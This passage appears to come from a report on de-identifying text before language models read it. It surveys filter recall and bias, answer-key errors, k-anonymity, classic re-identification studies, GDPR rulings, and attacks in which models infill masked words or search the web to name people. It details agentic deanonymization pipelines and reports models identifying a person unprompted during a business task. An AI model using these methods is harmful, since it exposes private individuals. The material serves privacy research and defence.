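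Overall recall ranged from 62.9% for spaCy to 97.4% for flair, both free language-processing libraries. Recall was 92.5% for Amazon's service, 96.0% for Microsoft's and 86.9% for Google's. All three services did better on names associated with White and Hispanic Americans than on names associated with Black and Asian Americans. Averaged over all nine systems, recall was higher for very rare White names than for more common Asian ones, so rarity alone does not explain the difference.

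The paper measures the gaps by averaging how far each group's recall is from overall recall. For race, this average was 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points for the three commercial services and 0.6 for flair. It was 4.5 for NeuroNER, the system trained on the 2014 competition notes, although its overall recall was 94.4%. Gaps between men's and women's names were much smaller, at most 1.3 points for any system.

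The names that systems missed most often were also English words or places, such as "An" or "Cleveland". To check whether this caused the racial gap, the team repeated the test using only first names with a second meaning, such as "Faith", "Prince" and "Young". Recall fell for every group, but for most systems the groups stayed in much the same order, so double meanings explain many misses but not the gap. Each of the 16 sets had only 20 first names and 20 surnames, so a single ambiguous name like "An" could affect a set's score.

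Zambare and colleagues changed the names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers in English notes. BERT models trained on American identifiers found 99% of the American ones, but only 83% of the French, 80% of the Hindi and Mandarin, 77% of the Spanish and 75% of the Bengali ones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model given written instructions found 95 to 97% in each of those five other groups, but it removed too much and processed only about ten words a second.

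More varied training data closes most of the gap. Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on identifiers from several languages and tested it on one they had left out. They did this for five languages, and recall ranged from 98.1% to 99.7%. Xiao and colleagues retrained NeuroNER on clinical notes containing only 160 names, drawn from all their name sets, and tested it on other names from the same sets. Recall rose from 95.3% to 97.8%, and the racial gap fell from 4.4 points to 1.9. When they used 160 of the most popular names instead, recall fell to 86.5% and the gap between common and rare names grew from 3.0 points to 11.8. A hospital that tunes a filter on invented notes filled with common names such as Smith and Davis could make it worse at catching other names.

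### Errors in the answer key

All these rates depend on a gold standard, and the Texas study shows how much an incomplete one can distort them. The expert confirmed that 49 of the 414 disputed removals were real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues then marked the same 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten most disputed notes, which added 227 items to the original 1,531.

The correction changed which instructions looked best. On the original gold standard, Sonnet had its highest F1 with the plain legal list, because local abbreviations it removed under the longer instructions could count as errors. On the corrected notes, Sonnet found 84.7% of items with the plain list and about 98% with the longer instructions. A hospital that relied on the original scores would have chosen the plain list, which left the hospital's own name in the text.

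Reviewing only what a filter flagged cannot reveal what it missed. OpenAI checked PII-Masking-300k by having a larger model review items that Privacy Filter had flagged and the dataset had not. About 10,000 turned out to be missing labels, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 decisions they checked. After OpenAI excluded these items, precision rose from 94.0% to 96.8%, while recall hardly moved, as one would expect from such a review. The Texas team drew its candidates for correction from several models and sets of instructions, so its audit could find identifiers that one version missed. An identifier that every model and every annotator overlooked would still be absent from the gold standard.

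Sometimes labels differ because they follow different definitions. Hsu and Berlin scored the same output from their detector against two sets of labels for the same texts. Its recall on social security numbers was 92.3% with their own labels and 23.7% with the original ones. The original labels include many numbers with no context to identify them, such as the passport number marked in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Hsu and Berlin require some evidence in the text. When two language models judged a sample of the disputed labels, their judgments matched Hsu and Berlin's about 70% of the time. But for a filter that has to keep document numbers from a reader, the original labels may be the safer guide, because a number can be a real passport number even if the text doesn't identify it as one.

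A filter can also learn to miss what its benchmark leaves unlabelled. NVIDIA's detector learned from a dataset that labels a web address as a whole but not the IP address inside it. The detector found 99.5% of IP addresses by that dataset's labels, but only 72.1% once Hsu and Berlin had added the embedded ones. The original score could not show these misses because the training and test labels had the same omission.

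### Scores that hide misses, and the cost of removing too much

Papers also use different measures, and some of these barely reflect misses. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that two of the papers they surveyed reported only accuracy, the share of all tokens that a system labels correctly. Personal details are rare, so accuracy is nearly always high. In their own test on American discharge summaries, a version of Presidio was 98% accurate but missed 34,674 of 141,413 personal tokens, about a quarter. A program that removed nothing would have been about 95% accurate.

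The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. The survey lists two papers that ran GPT-4 on the 2014 competition notes without giving it any examples. One reported an F1 of 0.99 and the other 0.58. Papers use different portions of the data and different instructions, and some don't publish their instructions, so readers often can't tell what caused such a gap.

Precision has a similar weakness, because needlessly removing "the" lowers it as much as needlessly removing a drug dose. Aghakasiri and colleagues sampled 500 needless removals from each of several systems, and a computer scientist and a physician checked whether each one had changed the medical content. On the Alberta letters, 89 of Llama 3.3's 500 removals had changed it, compared with 14 for a combination of Presidio and a medical version of BERT. On the American summaries, the count ranged from 252 for Llama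 to 444 for a tool called Deidentify. Physicians rated between 68% and 87% of these changes as serious, depending on the system and the notes.

On the Alberta letters, Llama had the highest rate of harm per needless removal, but it needlessly removed far fewer tokens than the combination did (2,404 against 29,609). Scaling up the samples gives roughly 430 harmful removals for Llama and 830 for the combination. Llama also missed fewer identifiers, with a recall of 99% against 96%.

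## What still identifies a person when every listed item is gone

A filter could remove every name, number and address from a letter and still leave text saying that the writer is 52, lives in Milford and works as a teacher. None of these details is unusual, but few people match all three. The table shows the eight patients of an invented clinic.

| Patient | Age | Town | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | Milford | driver |
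| B | 34 | Milford | teacher |
| C | 34 | Easton | driver |
| D | 34 | Easton | teacher |
| E | 52 | Milford | driver |
| F | 52 | Milford | teacher |
| G | 52 | Easton | driver |
| H | 52 | Easton | teacher |

Four patients are 52, four live in Milford and four are teachers. Only E and F are both 52 and living in Milford, and of those two only F is a teacher. Anyone who knows these three things about F can find F's record and read everything else in it.

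### Counting the people who fit

Privacy researchers measure this exposure with k-anonymity. A person is k-anonymous if k people, including them, share the same known details. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of values in it occurs at least k times. In the clinic's table, every combination occurs once, so k is 1. Without the job column, each combination of age and town would occur twice, and k would be 2.

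Even when a reader can't tell which of two records belongs to a person, they can still learn that the person has diabetes if both records list it.

The value of k also depends on the population. Suppose Milford has 120,000 inhabitants, of whom one in 80 is aged 52 and one in 50 is a teacher. If age and job are unrelated, about 120,000 / (80 × 50) = 30 people fit the letter. For a reader who knows only that the writer lives in Milford, k is 30. For the clinic's receptionist, who knows who the patients are, k is 1 for the same text. Another detail true of one person in a hundred, such as a recent hip operation, would probably be enough to single out the writer in the whole town.

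Some business secrets can be exposed in the same way. If a filter deletes the name of a company that is about to be taken over, the company's industry, country and size may still match only one candidate.

Recall on quasi-identifiers also depends on what the reader knows, since "teacher" needs removing only if the reader can find out who teaches. Several different deletions may each be correct. Deleting any one of the three columns in the clinic's table raises k to 2, so a gold standard that required deleting the job would wrongly penalise a filter that deleted the town.

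### Postcode, birth date and sex

The best-known estimate of how few details can identify someone comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which reports that five-digit postcode, date of birth and sex probably single out 87% of Americans.

Sweeney used summaries of the 1990 census, which gave the number of residents in each postcode by age group. The ages from 19 to 24 cover six years, so there are 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex. If a postcode had no more than 4,380 residents in that age group, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise none. Across all age groups, this gave 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%. With the town in place of the postcode, the share was 53%, and with the county it was 18%.

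The rule overcounts in small groups, because some people share a birthday. If 4,380 people were spread at random across 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them would have a combination no one else had. The rule also leaves out unique people in groups above the limit, but most Americans lived in postcodes where their age group was below the limit.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, calculated the expected number of unique people instead of using Sweeney's counting rule. If n residents of a postcode share a sex and a year of birth, and births are spread evenly over the year, the expected number who share their birthday with no one else in the group is n × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. For 100 residents this gives 76. Golle found that 61% of Americans were unique in 1990 and 63% in 2000. Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's analysis needed to explain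 why its figure was higher, at 87%, but suspected the 1990 postcode data. Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of the gap.

Golle's figures for 2000 also show how much the precision of each detail matters:

| Known in addition to sex | Unique within county | Unique within postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Exact birth date | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Birth month and year | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Birth year only | 0.0% | 0.2% |

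The typical American under 50 shares a sex, birth year and postcode with about 200 people, and a sex, birth year and county with about 3,000. This supports the Safe Harbor rule that only the year of a date may stay. If a filter misses someone's full date of birth, that person can lose most of this protection.

Sweeney had already used these details to identify William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data that had no names. She bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and matched it to the hospital data. The list gave voters' names, addresses, birth dates and sex.

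### Film ratings and hospital stays

An attacker can identify a person from details much less obvious than a birth date or postcode. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. It had removed the subscribers' names, leaving the films, the ratings and their dates.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an attacker would need to know to find one subscriber's record. Their program compares a few known ratings with every record, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It reports a match only if the best record scores well ahead of the runner-up. An attacker with eight ratings could single out 99% of records, even if two ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate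 to three days were enough. Without dates, 84% of subscribers were identifiable from six correct ratings out of eight, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated.

In these tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix data itself. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the method on the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website. They found two very strong matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best candidates. They couldn't confirm the matches with Netflix and presented them as a proof of concept, so the experiment doesn't show how many subscribers an attacker could have named.

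The method works because almost no two people have the same taste in obscure films. Making such data k-anonymous would mean removing most of it. Nobody can say in advance which films are quasi-identifiers, because any film becomes one if the attacker knows that the subscriber watched it. A colleague might learn enough from a conversation at work.

In the Washington State experiment, the background knowledge came from newspapers. For $50, anyone could buy a file of all 648,384 hospital stays in the state in 2011, with 88 fields for each stay but no names or street addresses. Sweeney (2013), in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, searched that year's local news for reports of people going to hospital, mostly after road accidents and assaults. The reports usually included the person's name, age, home town and hospital, and an account of what had happened. After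 excluding people treated in other states, Sweeney had 81 to look for in the file.

Sweeney looked up each person in an online public-records service to get a date of birth and postcode. A program then searched the hospital file for stays with the same sex, age, postcode, hospital and month of admission, and a diagnosis that fitted the report. If nothing matched, it searched again without one or two of these details. It found exactly one record for 35 people, several for 21 and none for 25. A journalist picked 15 of the 35 and reached eight, who all confirmed the record was theirs.

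People who had not been matched to a record could still be identifiable. Sweeney gave five difficult cases to a temporary worker with no training in computing or medicine, who solved them all in two days by searching the web. In one case, a footballer's record listed the club's postcode instead of the player's own.

The news reports had already made the accidents public, but ten of the 35 records also mentioned matters such as drug or alcohol dependence, sexually transmitted disease or payment problems.

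### How well the standards hold up

These experiments do not show that data prepared to the legal standard is easy to re-identify. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 successful attacks in the literature up to October 2010. The attacks re-identified 26% of records on average, but 12 of the 14 used data that did not meet existing standards. Weld's record included a full date of birth and a five-digit postcode, both of which Safe Harbor forbids. The Netflix data would have failed too, because it included dates.

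Only one attack was on health data that met the Safe Harbor standard, and it correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people (0.013%). Sweeney's later Washington study used a state file that was exempt from HIPAA and contained full postcodes, the month of discharge and ages in months, so it does not contradict this result.

The reply is a strong answer to anyone who cites Weld or Netflix as proof that de-identification fails. It is much weaker as evidence that de-identification works, because it rests on a single test of health data. El Emam and colleagues call the evidence insufficient to judge, and note that researchers may not publish failed attacks and malicious attackers may not publish successful ones. They also had an interest in the question, since all of them did consulting work on de-identification. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, added that El Emam had founded Privacy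 Analytics, a company in the field.

*Risks to Patient Privacy*, a later study by Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, repeated the newspaper method in Maine and Vermont and tested the standard more directly. In the data as the states released it, 28.3% of the people named in Maine's news and 34% of those named in Vermont's matched exactly one record. When the researchers cut the data down to the Safe Harbor standard, the share fell to 3.2% in Maine (8 of 244 people) and 10.6% in Vermont (5 of 47).

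These figures are far higher than 0.013% because Yoo and colleagues divided by the number of people whose hospital visit they already knew about. Maine's file held 105,808 stays, so eight matches are 0.008% of its records. The 0.013% figure describes the risk to the average patient from someone who searches the whole file. The higher figures are a better guide to what a neighbour, employer or journalist could do after learning that a particular person had been in hospital.

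The review also covers a different kind of data from most of what reaches a language model. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) notes that none of the review's six attacks on health data involved clinical text. The paper argues for keeping such text in a secure environment, where approved researchers can read it but cannot match it against other data. A filter in front of a commercial model does not prevent such matching, and the recipient may have other data and a search engine.

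### Marking quasi-identifiers in free text

The owner of a hospital file can count how many people share each combination of values because the file has fixed fields, whereas a letter can mention anything. To test filters on free text, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, annotated 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which describe people's jobs, families, illnesses and movements in detail.

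Twelve law students marked up the court judgments. For each judgment, they received the name of one person to protect. They first marked all the personal information, then classified each item as a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or safe to leave. In one case they masked the applicant's name as a direct identifier and the year of birth, employer, profession, laboratory and city as quasi-identifiers. They left "Director", which reveals little once the rest is masked.

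The students had to ask whether a motivated outsider could know or find out each detail. A hospital admission date usually counted as knowable, but the exact time of a trip to the shops did not. They treated anything people can typically find on the web as known, except the judgment itself. Including it would have made the exercise pointless, because anyone could find the original by searching for a sentence from the masked text.

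Of 155,006 marked items, 4.4% were direct identifiers, 63.4% were quasi-identifiers and the rest could stay. The benchmark scores the two kinds of identifier separately because, if it pooled them, a filter could leave in every direct identifier and still have a recall of 93.6%.

The benchmark by Pilán and colleagues also counts a person, place or date as protected only if the filter has masked every mention of it. If a name occurs four times and the filter removes three, ordinary recall is 75%, but a reader can still see the name.

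The students' choices of what to mask matched only about two-thirds of the time when Pilán and colleagues compared them item by item. Some of the disagreement was error, but some arose because different sets of deletions can protect the same person. The benchmark therefore keeps each student's version and averages a filter's recall over all of them.

Even so, its scores hold only for the attacker the students had in mind. In Charpentier and Lison's *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), a model trying to guess the masked items in these judgments recovered about 15% of them with general background documents, but 57% with access to the originals.

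### Details that no span contains

Annotators can mark only what is in the text, but a reader may infer things the text never mentions. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". The comment contains no name, place or number, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are particularly common.

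Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles. They read the comments and recorded what they could tell about each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, job, income and relationship status. They then had nine language models guess the same details from the comments. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched about 95% of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took about 1/240 of the time.

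The 85% measures agreement with careful human readers, not with facts the writers had confirmed. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, so the rate for ordinary text may well be lower. But the comparison was partly unfair to the models, because the researchers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for difficult cases.

After commercial tools had anonymised the comments, the models could still infer many attributes, including age and location, from regional slang and other context. A filter that removes spans has difficulty with such clues, which may be a turn of phrase or a habit of spelling. The gold standard can miss the same clues, so a filter can have perfect recall on a text that still reveals where its author lives.

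Knowing that someone lives in Melbourne isn't enough to identify them, but the inferred details are quasi-identifiers, which a reader can combine just as Sweeney combined postcodes and birth dates. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, have since built agents that then search the web for the person's name.

### The reader's means in European law

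Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an "identified or identifiable" person and has no list like Safe Harbor's. According to its preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the data's holder or somebody else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account factors such as cost, time and the technology available. If nobody can reasonably be expected to identify the person, the data is anonymous and the regulation does not apply.

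This leaves open whose means count when one organisation can identify people and another cannot, which the EU Court of Justice addressed in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to comment on its handling of the bank. It sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to the writers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the writers that Deloitte would receive their data.

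The court decided that coded data may not be personal data in the hands of a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the writers. But the SRB could identify them, and the court assessed the SRB's duty to inform them from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. The SRB therefore had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

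The same reasoning would apply to a hospital that filters notes and keeps a list for restoring the names. The notes remain personal data for the hospital. Whether they are also personal data for the company that runs the stronger model depends on what that company could find out from the text and other sources. Since the test includes available technology, a note that is anonymous to one reader may be personal data for a more capable one.

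In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a recipient-based test into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The Commission would also gain the power to specify when coded data stops being personal for particular recipients. In February 2026 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, urged legislators to reject the new definition. They argued that it went further than the court's ruling and would weaken protection.

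## How stronger readers recover what was removed

Researchers test how much a reader can recover from filtered text by giving the text to a model and counting what it recovers. Some have the model guess the word behind each placeholder, while others have it search the web to identify the person. The two methods can give very different results, because a model may restore many deleted words without identifying the person, or identify the person without restoring any words.

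### Guessing the masked words

Charpentier and Lison tried to recover the identifying details that annotators had masked in the 127 court judgments in the test portion of Pilán and colleagues' benchmark. For each judgment, a search program picks the 100 most relevant documents from a library that serves as the attacker's background knowledge, and cuts them into passages. For each masked item, a second program picks the ten passages most likely to contain the answer. A language model with 4 billion parameters reads these passages and the text around the gap, then proposes an answer. The attack fills in each gap before moving to the next, so earlier guesses become context for later ones.

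An early mistake can therefore mislead the rest of the run. To reduce this risk, Charpentier and Lison ran the attack in several orders and combined the answers, weighting each by the probability the model had given it. If two runs propose Ankara with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and a third proposes Izmir with 0.6, Ankara wins by 0.7 to 0.6. They also compared the ordinary version of the model with one trained to reason at length before answering, which took about 25 times as long. The table gives the share of masked items that each version recovered exactly:

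| Attacker | General background | Original judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, one random order | 11.5% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary model, all orders combined | 14.5% | 48.7% |
| Reasoning model, one random order | 14.1% | 53.7% |
| Reasoning model, all orders combined | 15.3% | 57.2% |

The best attacker recovered 6.6% of direct identifiers and 16.2% of quasi-identifiers when given general background, and 81.5% and 55.2% when given the original judgments. Names are harder to guess from context than quasi-identifiers such as dates and places, but they are easy to copy from a document that contains them. Copying the correct date or place is probably harder, because a judgment mentions many of them.

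The "general" background was more helpful than the term suggests. It included articles and blog posts that a language model had written about the same cases, as well as legal reports and the court's summaries. A reader who knew nothing about a case would probably recover less than 15%.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, varied the background knowledge in finer steps. It used a smaller model, with 335 million parameters, that they had trained to fill gaps. These are the shares it recovered exactly:

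| Text | No documents | General background | Plus the other originals | Plus this text's original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 0.8% | 11.3% | 14.3% | 66.0% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 6.3% | 7.6% | 9.6% | 80.1% |
| Invented hospital notes | 18.3% | 18.9% | 42.3% | 90.9% |

In the hospital notes, removed details were at risk even if the attacker did not have the original. There were 298 notes on 85 patients, so the other notes often concerned the same patient, and giving the attacker access to them more than doubled recovery. If a filter misses a detail in one note, the reader may use it to restore the same detail in the patient's other notes. Real notes may be harder to attack, since these all came from a single generator and resembled one another.

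Court judgments are public, but hospital notes and contracts usually aren't. The original of such a document may still reach the same reader, for example if somebody uploaded the file before the company installed a filter. The last column is a guide to that case, and the columns to its left are a better guide when the original has never left the organisation. The same applies to business secrets, but only the last column is relevant for a random password.

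Restoring a few of the masked items barely helped to identify anyone. In the earlier paper, Charpentier and Lison gave a ranking model each judgment and a list of 127 names. With the masks in place, the right name was among the model's top ten for 28.3% of judgments, compared with about 8% for random guessing. This rose to 31.5% when the attacker filled the gaps using general background, which restored about a tenth of the masked items, and to 61.4% when it used the originals.

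### Searching the web for the person

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and choose its next step based on the results. It can look for a person who fits the whole text, so it doesn't need to recover each removed detail.

Lermen and colleagues tested such an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so their identities could be checked. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account names and links, but kept details such as interests and institutions. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) from these summaries. It named the wrong person in 25 cases, so 90% of the names it gave were right. In most of the remaining cases it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

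People who publish their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. The agent did worse on Reddit users who had asked for career advice, naming 9 of 36. After the direct identifiers were removed, many of their posts contained only general discussion of software.

Several groups have also attacked text redacted for publication. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a published work and had an agent look for it. The agent found the work in six cases. The search took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents per interview. Some of these works were dissertations, which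 have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee's identity to a short list.

Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists' interviews. Their agent gave 11 names, and they judged nine correct. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed six but could not tell whether these were the same six Li had found.

None of these researchers had a list of the interviewees, so they checked each match by hand, comparing the interview with the publications. A convincing match could still be wrong, and someone no agent found may still be identifiable. The redaction was also light. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw interviews and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". These results are therefore weak evidence about what careful redaction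 could achieve.

Ko and colleagues also tested chatbot conversations, which are closer to what a filter in front of a commercial model would handle. From 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, they selected 30 that touched on private matters and masked names, email addresses and file paths. Their agent combined clues from several conversations and correctly named one person. The researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from their own group. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad category of people. The researchers did not know how many users had written the 30 conversations, so they could not calculate an identification rate.

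A reader may also identify someone without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models two invented tables of ten records each, with exactly one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. The match was easy to spot in such small tables, and answering the question required comparing them. An instruction to protect privacy cut the rate to 7% or less for all three models, but they also completed fewer tasks.

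### Finding one account among 89,000

The success of a web search depends on both the agent and the search engine, so Lermen and colleagues also built an attack that uses a fixed dataset. A model first removes direct identifiers from about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, and the attack then searches those accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. The researchers set each method's confidence threshold so that 99% of its reported matches were right, then counted how many people it found.

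A classical method, adapted from Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix data, compared profiles on 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, and found 0.1% of the people. A second method turned a summary of each profile into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picked the account with the closest list. It found 4.4%. In the full attack, one language model chose from the 100 closest accounts and a stronger one checked the choice. This found 45.1%, or 36.0% when the checking model reasoned less. Most of the improvement came from having a model read a shortlist that a simpler method had produced. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives 33.0% for what seems to be the same test.

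Every person in this test had an account to find. A real attacker doesn't know whether each person has one, and matches are less reliable when many people don't. Suppose an attacker picks the right account for 50% of the people who have one, a wrong account for 1% of them, and an account for 1% of the people who have none. If everyone has an account, 98% of the attacker's matches are right. If only 100 people in 10,000 have one, the attacker gets 50 right matches and 100 wrong ones.

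An attacker can counter this by reporting only its most confident matches. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, then used the measured error rates to calculate how the attack would perform if matches were rarer. Even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the attack would find at least 9% of those who did, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct.

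### Fifty-three interviews after filtering

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well different filters stop such agents. They ran an agent on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and kept the 53 in which it had found a specific person or small group, with evidence that experts could check. They then filtered these interviews in several ways and gave the results to three attackers with web search.

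The filters included Presidio, the name recogniser with patterns described earlier, and two that each used a single request to a language model, one with brief instructions and one with detailed ones. Another, an iterative rewriter designed by Staab's group, has a model infer personal details from the text, rewrites the text to block those inferences, and repeats both steps several times. DP-MLM, a noise-based method, replaces words partly at random. Its setting ε controls the amount of noise, with lower values giving more.

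The paper's own method, AURA, works in three steps:

1. An agent with web search tries to identify the speaker from the original interview. A model turns the details that gave the speaker away into categories, such as research area or software used, and adds them to eight standard ones, the same details that Staab and colleagues' models had guessed from Reddit comments.
2. A model rewrites the interview until it can no longer infer these details, or for at most five rounds. AURA compares the result with the original and turns every passage that changed into a gap.
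3. A model writes four sets of replacements for the gaps. AURA checks how much each set reveals and chooses the safest, using the loss of useful content only to break ties.

To measure utility, Li and colleagues listed 340 facts about who the speakers were and 732 about how they used AI. They paired each fact about a speaker with each fact about that speaker's use of AI. A pair might link "health services researcher" with "gives AI the tasks that are easy to check". A pair survived filtering only if a model could still find both facts in the text. The table gives the number of the 53 speakers that each attacker identified, and the share of pairs that survived:

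| Filter | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One request, detailed | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One request, brief | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Iterative rewriter | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard categories (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, categories fitted to each text (GPT-4.1) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
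| AURA, categories fitted to each text (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |

With 53 interviews, the margins of error are wide. A count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%, and a count of seven with a true rate between 5.5% and 25.3%. The gap between Presidio and AURA is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the versions of AURA with fitted categories could be.

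These counts also describe people already known to be identifiable. The 53 speakers are 4.2% of the 1,250 interviewees, and the 40 whom GPT-5.4-mini identified after Presidio are 3.2%. The true share could be higher, because a better attacker might identify people the first agent missed. The 75% rate applies to people with a distinctive public record and is not a good estimate for an ordinary set of interviews.

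AURA's better protection came mainly from fitting the categories to each text. With the eight standard categories and the same underlying model, the attackers identified an average of 10.7 speakers, compared with 11 for the iterative rewriter. Fitted categories lowered this to 3.3, with almost no change in utility. In the Qwen version, DeepSeek, a different model, searched for the revealing details, so AURA had not simply adapted to the three attackers.

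An organisation using AURA can run the Qwen model on its own machines, but the agent that finds the revealing details has to read the original text and send queries about it to a search engine. This is difficult for a filter meant to keep that text away from outsiders, so AURA suits a researcher preparing interviews for publication better than a hospital filtering each note before a model reads it.

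The lost utility was mostly information about the speakers. The Qwen version with fitted categories kept 97.5% of the facts about how people used AI, but only 75.0% of those about who they were. This loss matters less to a user who wants help with a task than to a sociologist comparing professions.

The noise-based method did worse overall. At ε = 10 it stopped every attack but left nothing usable. At ε = 100 it kept less utility than AURA, and the attackers still identified up to 13 speakers.

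### Why the detailed instructions did worse

The attackers identified about twice as many speakers when the sanitising model had detailed instructions as when it had brief ones. The brief instructions were to remove sensitive information so that nobody could identify the speaker, while keeping the insights. The detailed instructions listed what to generalise, including names, organisations, tools and revealing combinations of role, place and time, but also called for small, local edits that left the rest as intact as possible.

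The second set of demands seems to have outweighed the first. After the detailed request, 97.6% of the facts about the speakers remained, compared with 88.8% after the brief request and 97.9% after Presidio. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of resolving the conflict between privacy and utility in a single request. They did not test the instructions one by one, so the demand for small edits is the most likely cause, but this is unproven.

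Human raters also checked 16 passages from each version for false information. They found it in half of those from the brief instructions and about a third of those from the detailed ones. The sample is small, but a model with more freedom to change a text can also invent more.

### What comes from ability and what from access

A reader may recover more because it reasons better or because it has more information. Charpentier and Lison's experiment on the court judgments separates these two causes fairly well. Giving the attacker the originals raised recovery by 26 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of runs. Using reasoning and combining runs together added only 4 points when the attacker had general background, but 20 when it had the originals. A more able reader gains much more when the answer is in its documents but hard to find than when the answer is missing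 from them.

Ko and colleagues measured ability alone by repeating the Netflix attack without web access. Each attacker received a few of a person's film ratings, with errors added, and had to find that person among 1,000 subscribers. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found 99.0% of the people, about as many as the classical method. With two, GPT-5 found 79.2%, while the classical method found 56.0 to 60.2%, depending on its settings. Ability therefore mattered most when there was little evidence. However, Claude 4.5 did worse than the classical method with two ratings, finding only 53.3%.

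*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of re-identification with and without web search. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew whom each interview described. With search, the five best attackers named the right person in 47 to 48% of interviews. Without it, three recent models that anyone can download named the right person in 15 to 28%, using only what they learned in training. Turning off a reader's web search therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it. The rate from memory would probably be much lower for hospital patients, most of whom have never publicised themselves online.

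When the right person appeared in the search results, the attackers named that person 91% of the time. Getting the person to appear was harder, and even the most successful attacker managed it in only 53% of interviews. This step depends on the model's ability as well as its access, because the model decides what to search for. When Wen and Li had GPT-5 Mini reason more with the same search engine, it found the person's name in 43% of interviews, up from 27%, and its accuracy rose from 25% to 39%.

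Wen and Li then used Presidio to filter 143 of the interviews, all of which at least one attacker had already identified. It changed only 0.42% of the characters and lowered the attackers' average success from 75.1% to 62.0%. At least one attacker still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a role together with a project and a time period.

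A small model can learn to find some of these phrases. Wen and Li trained one with 7 billion parameters on records of successful attacks to mark the passages that had given people away. Deleting those it marked removed 2.6% of the text and lowered the attacks' average success rate to 35.1%. Because the model was trained on the same attackers that then tested it, it could protect less well against a new one.

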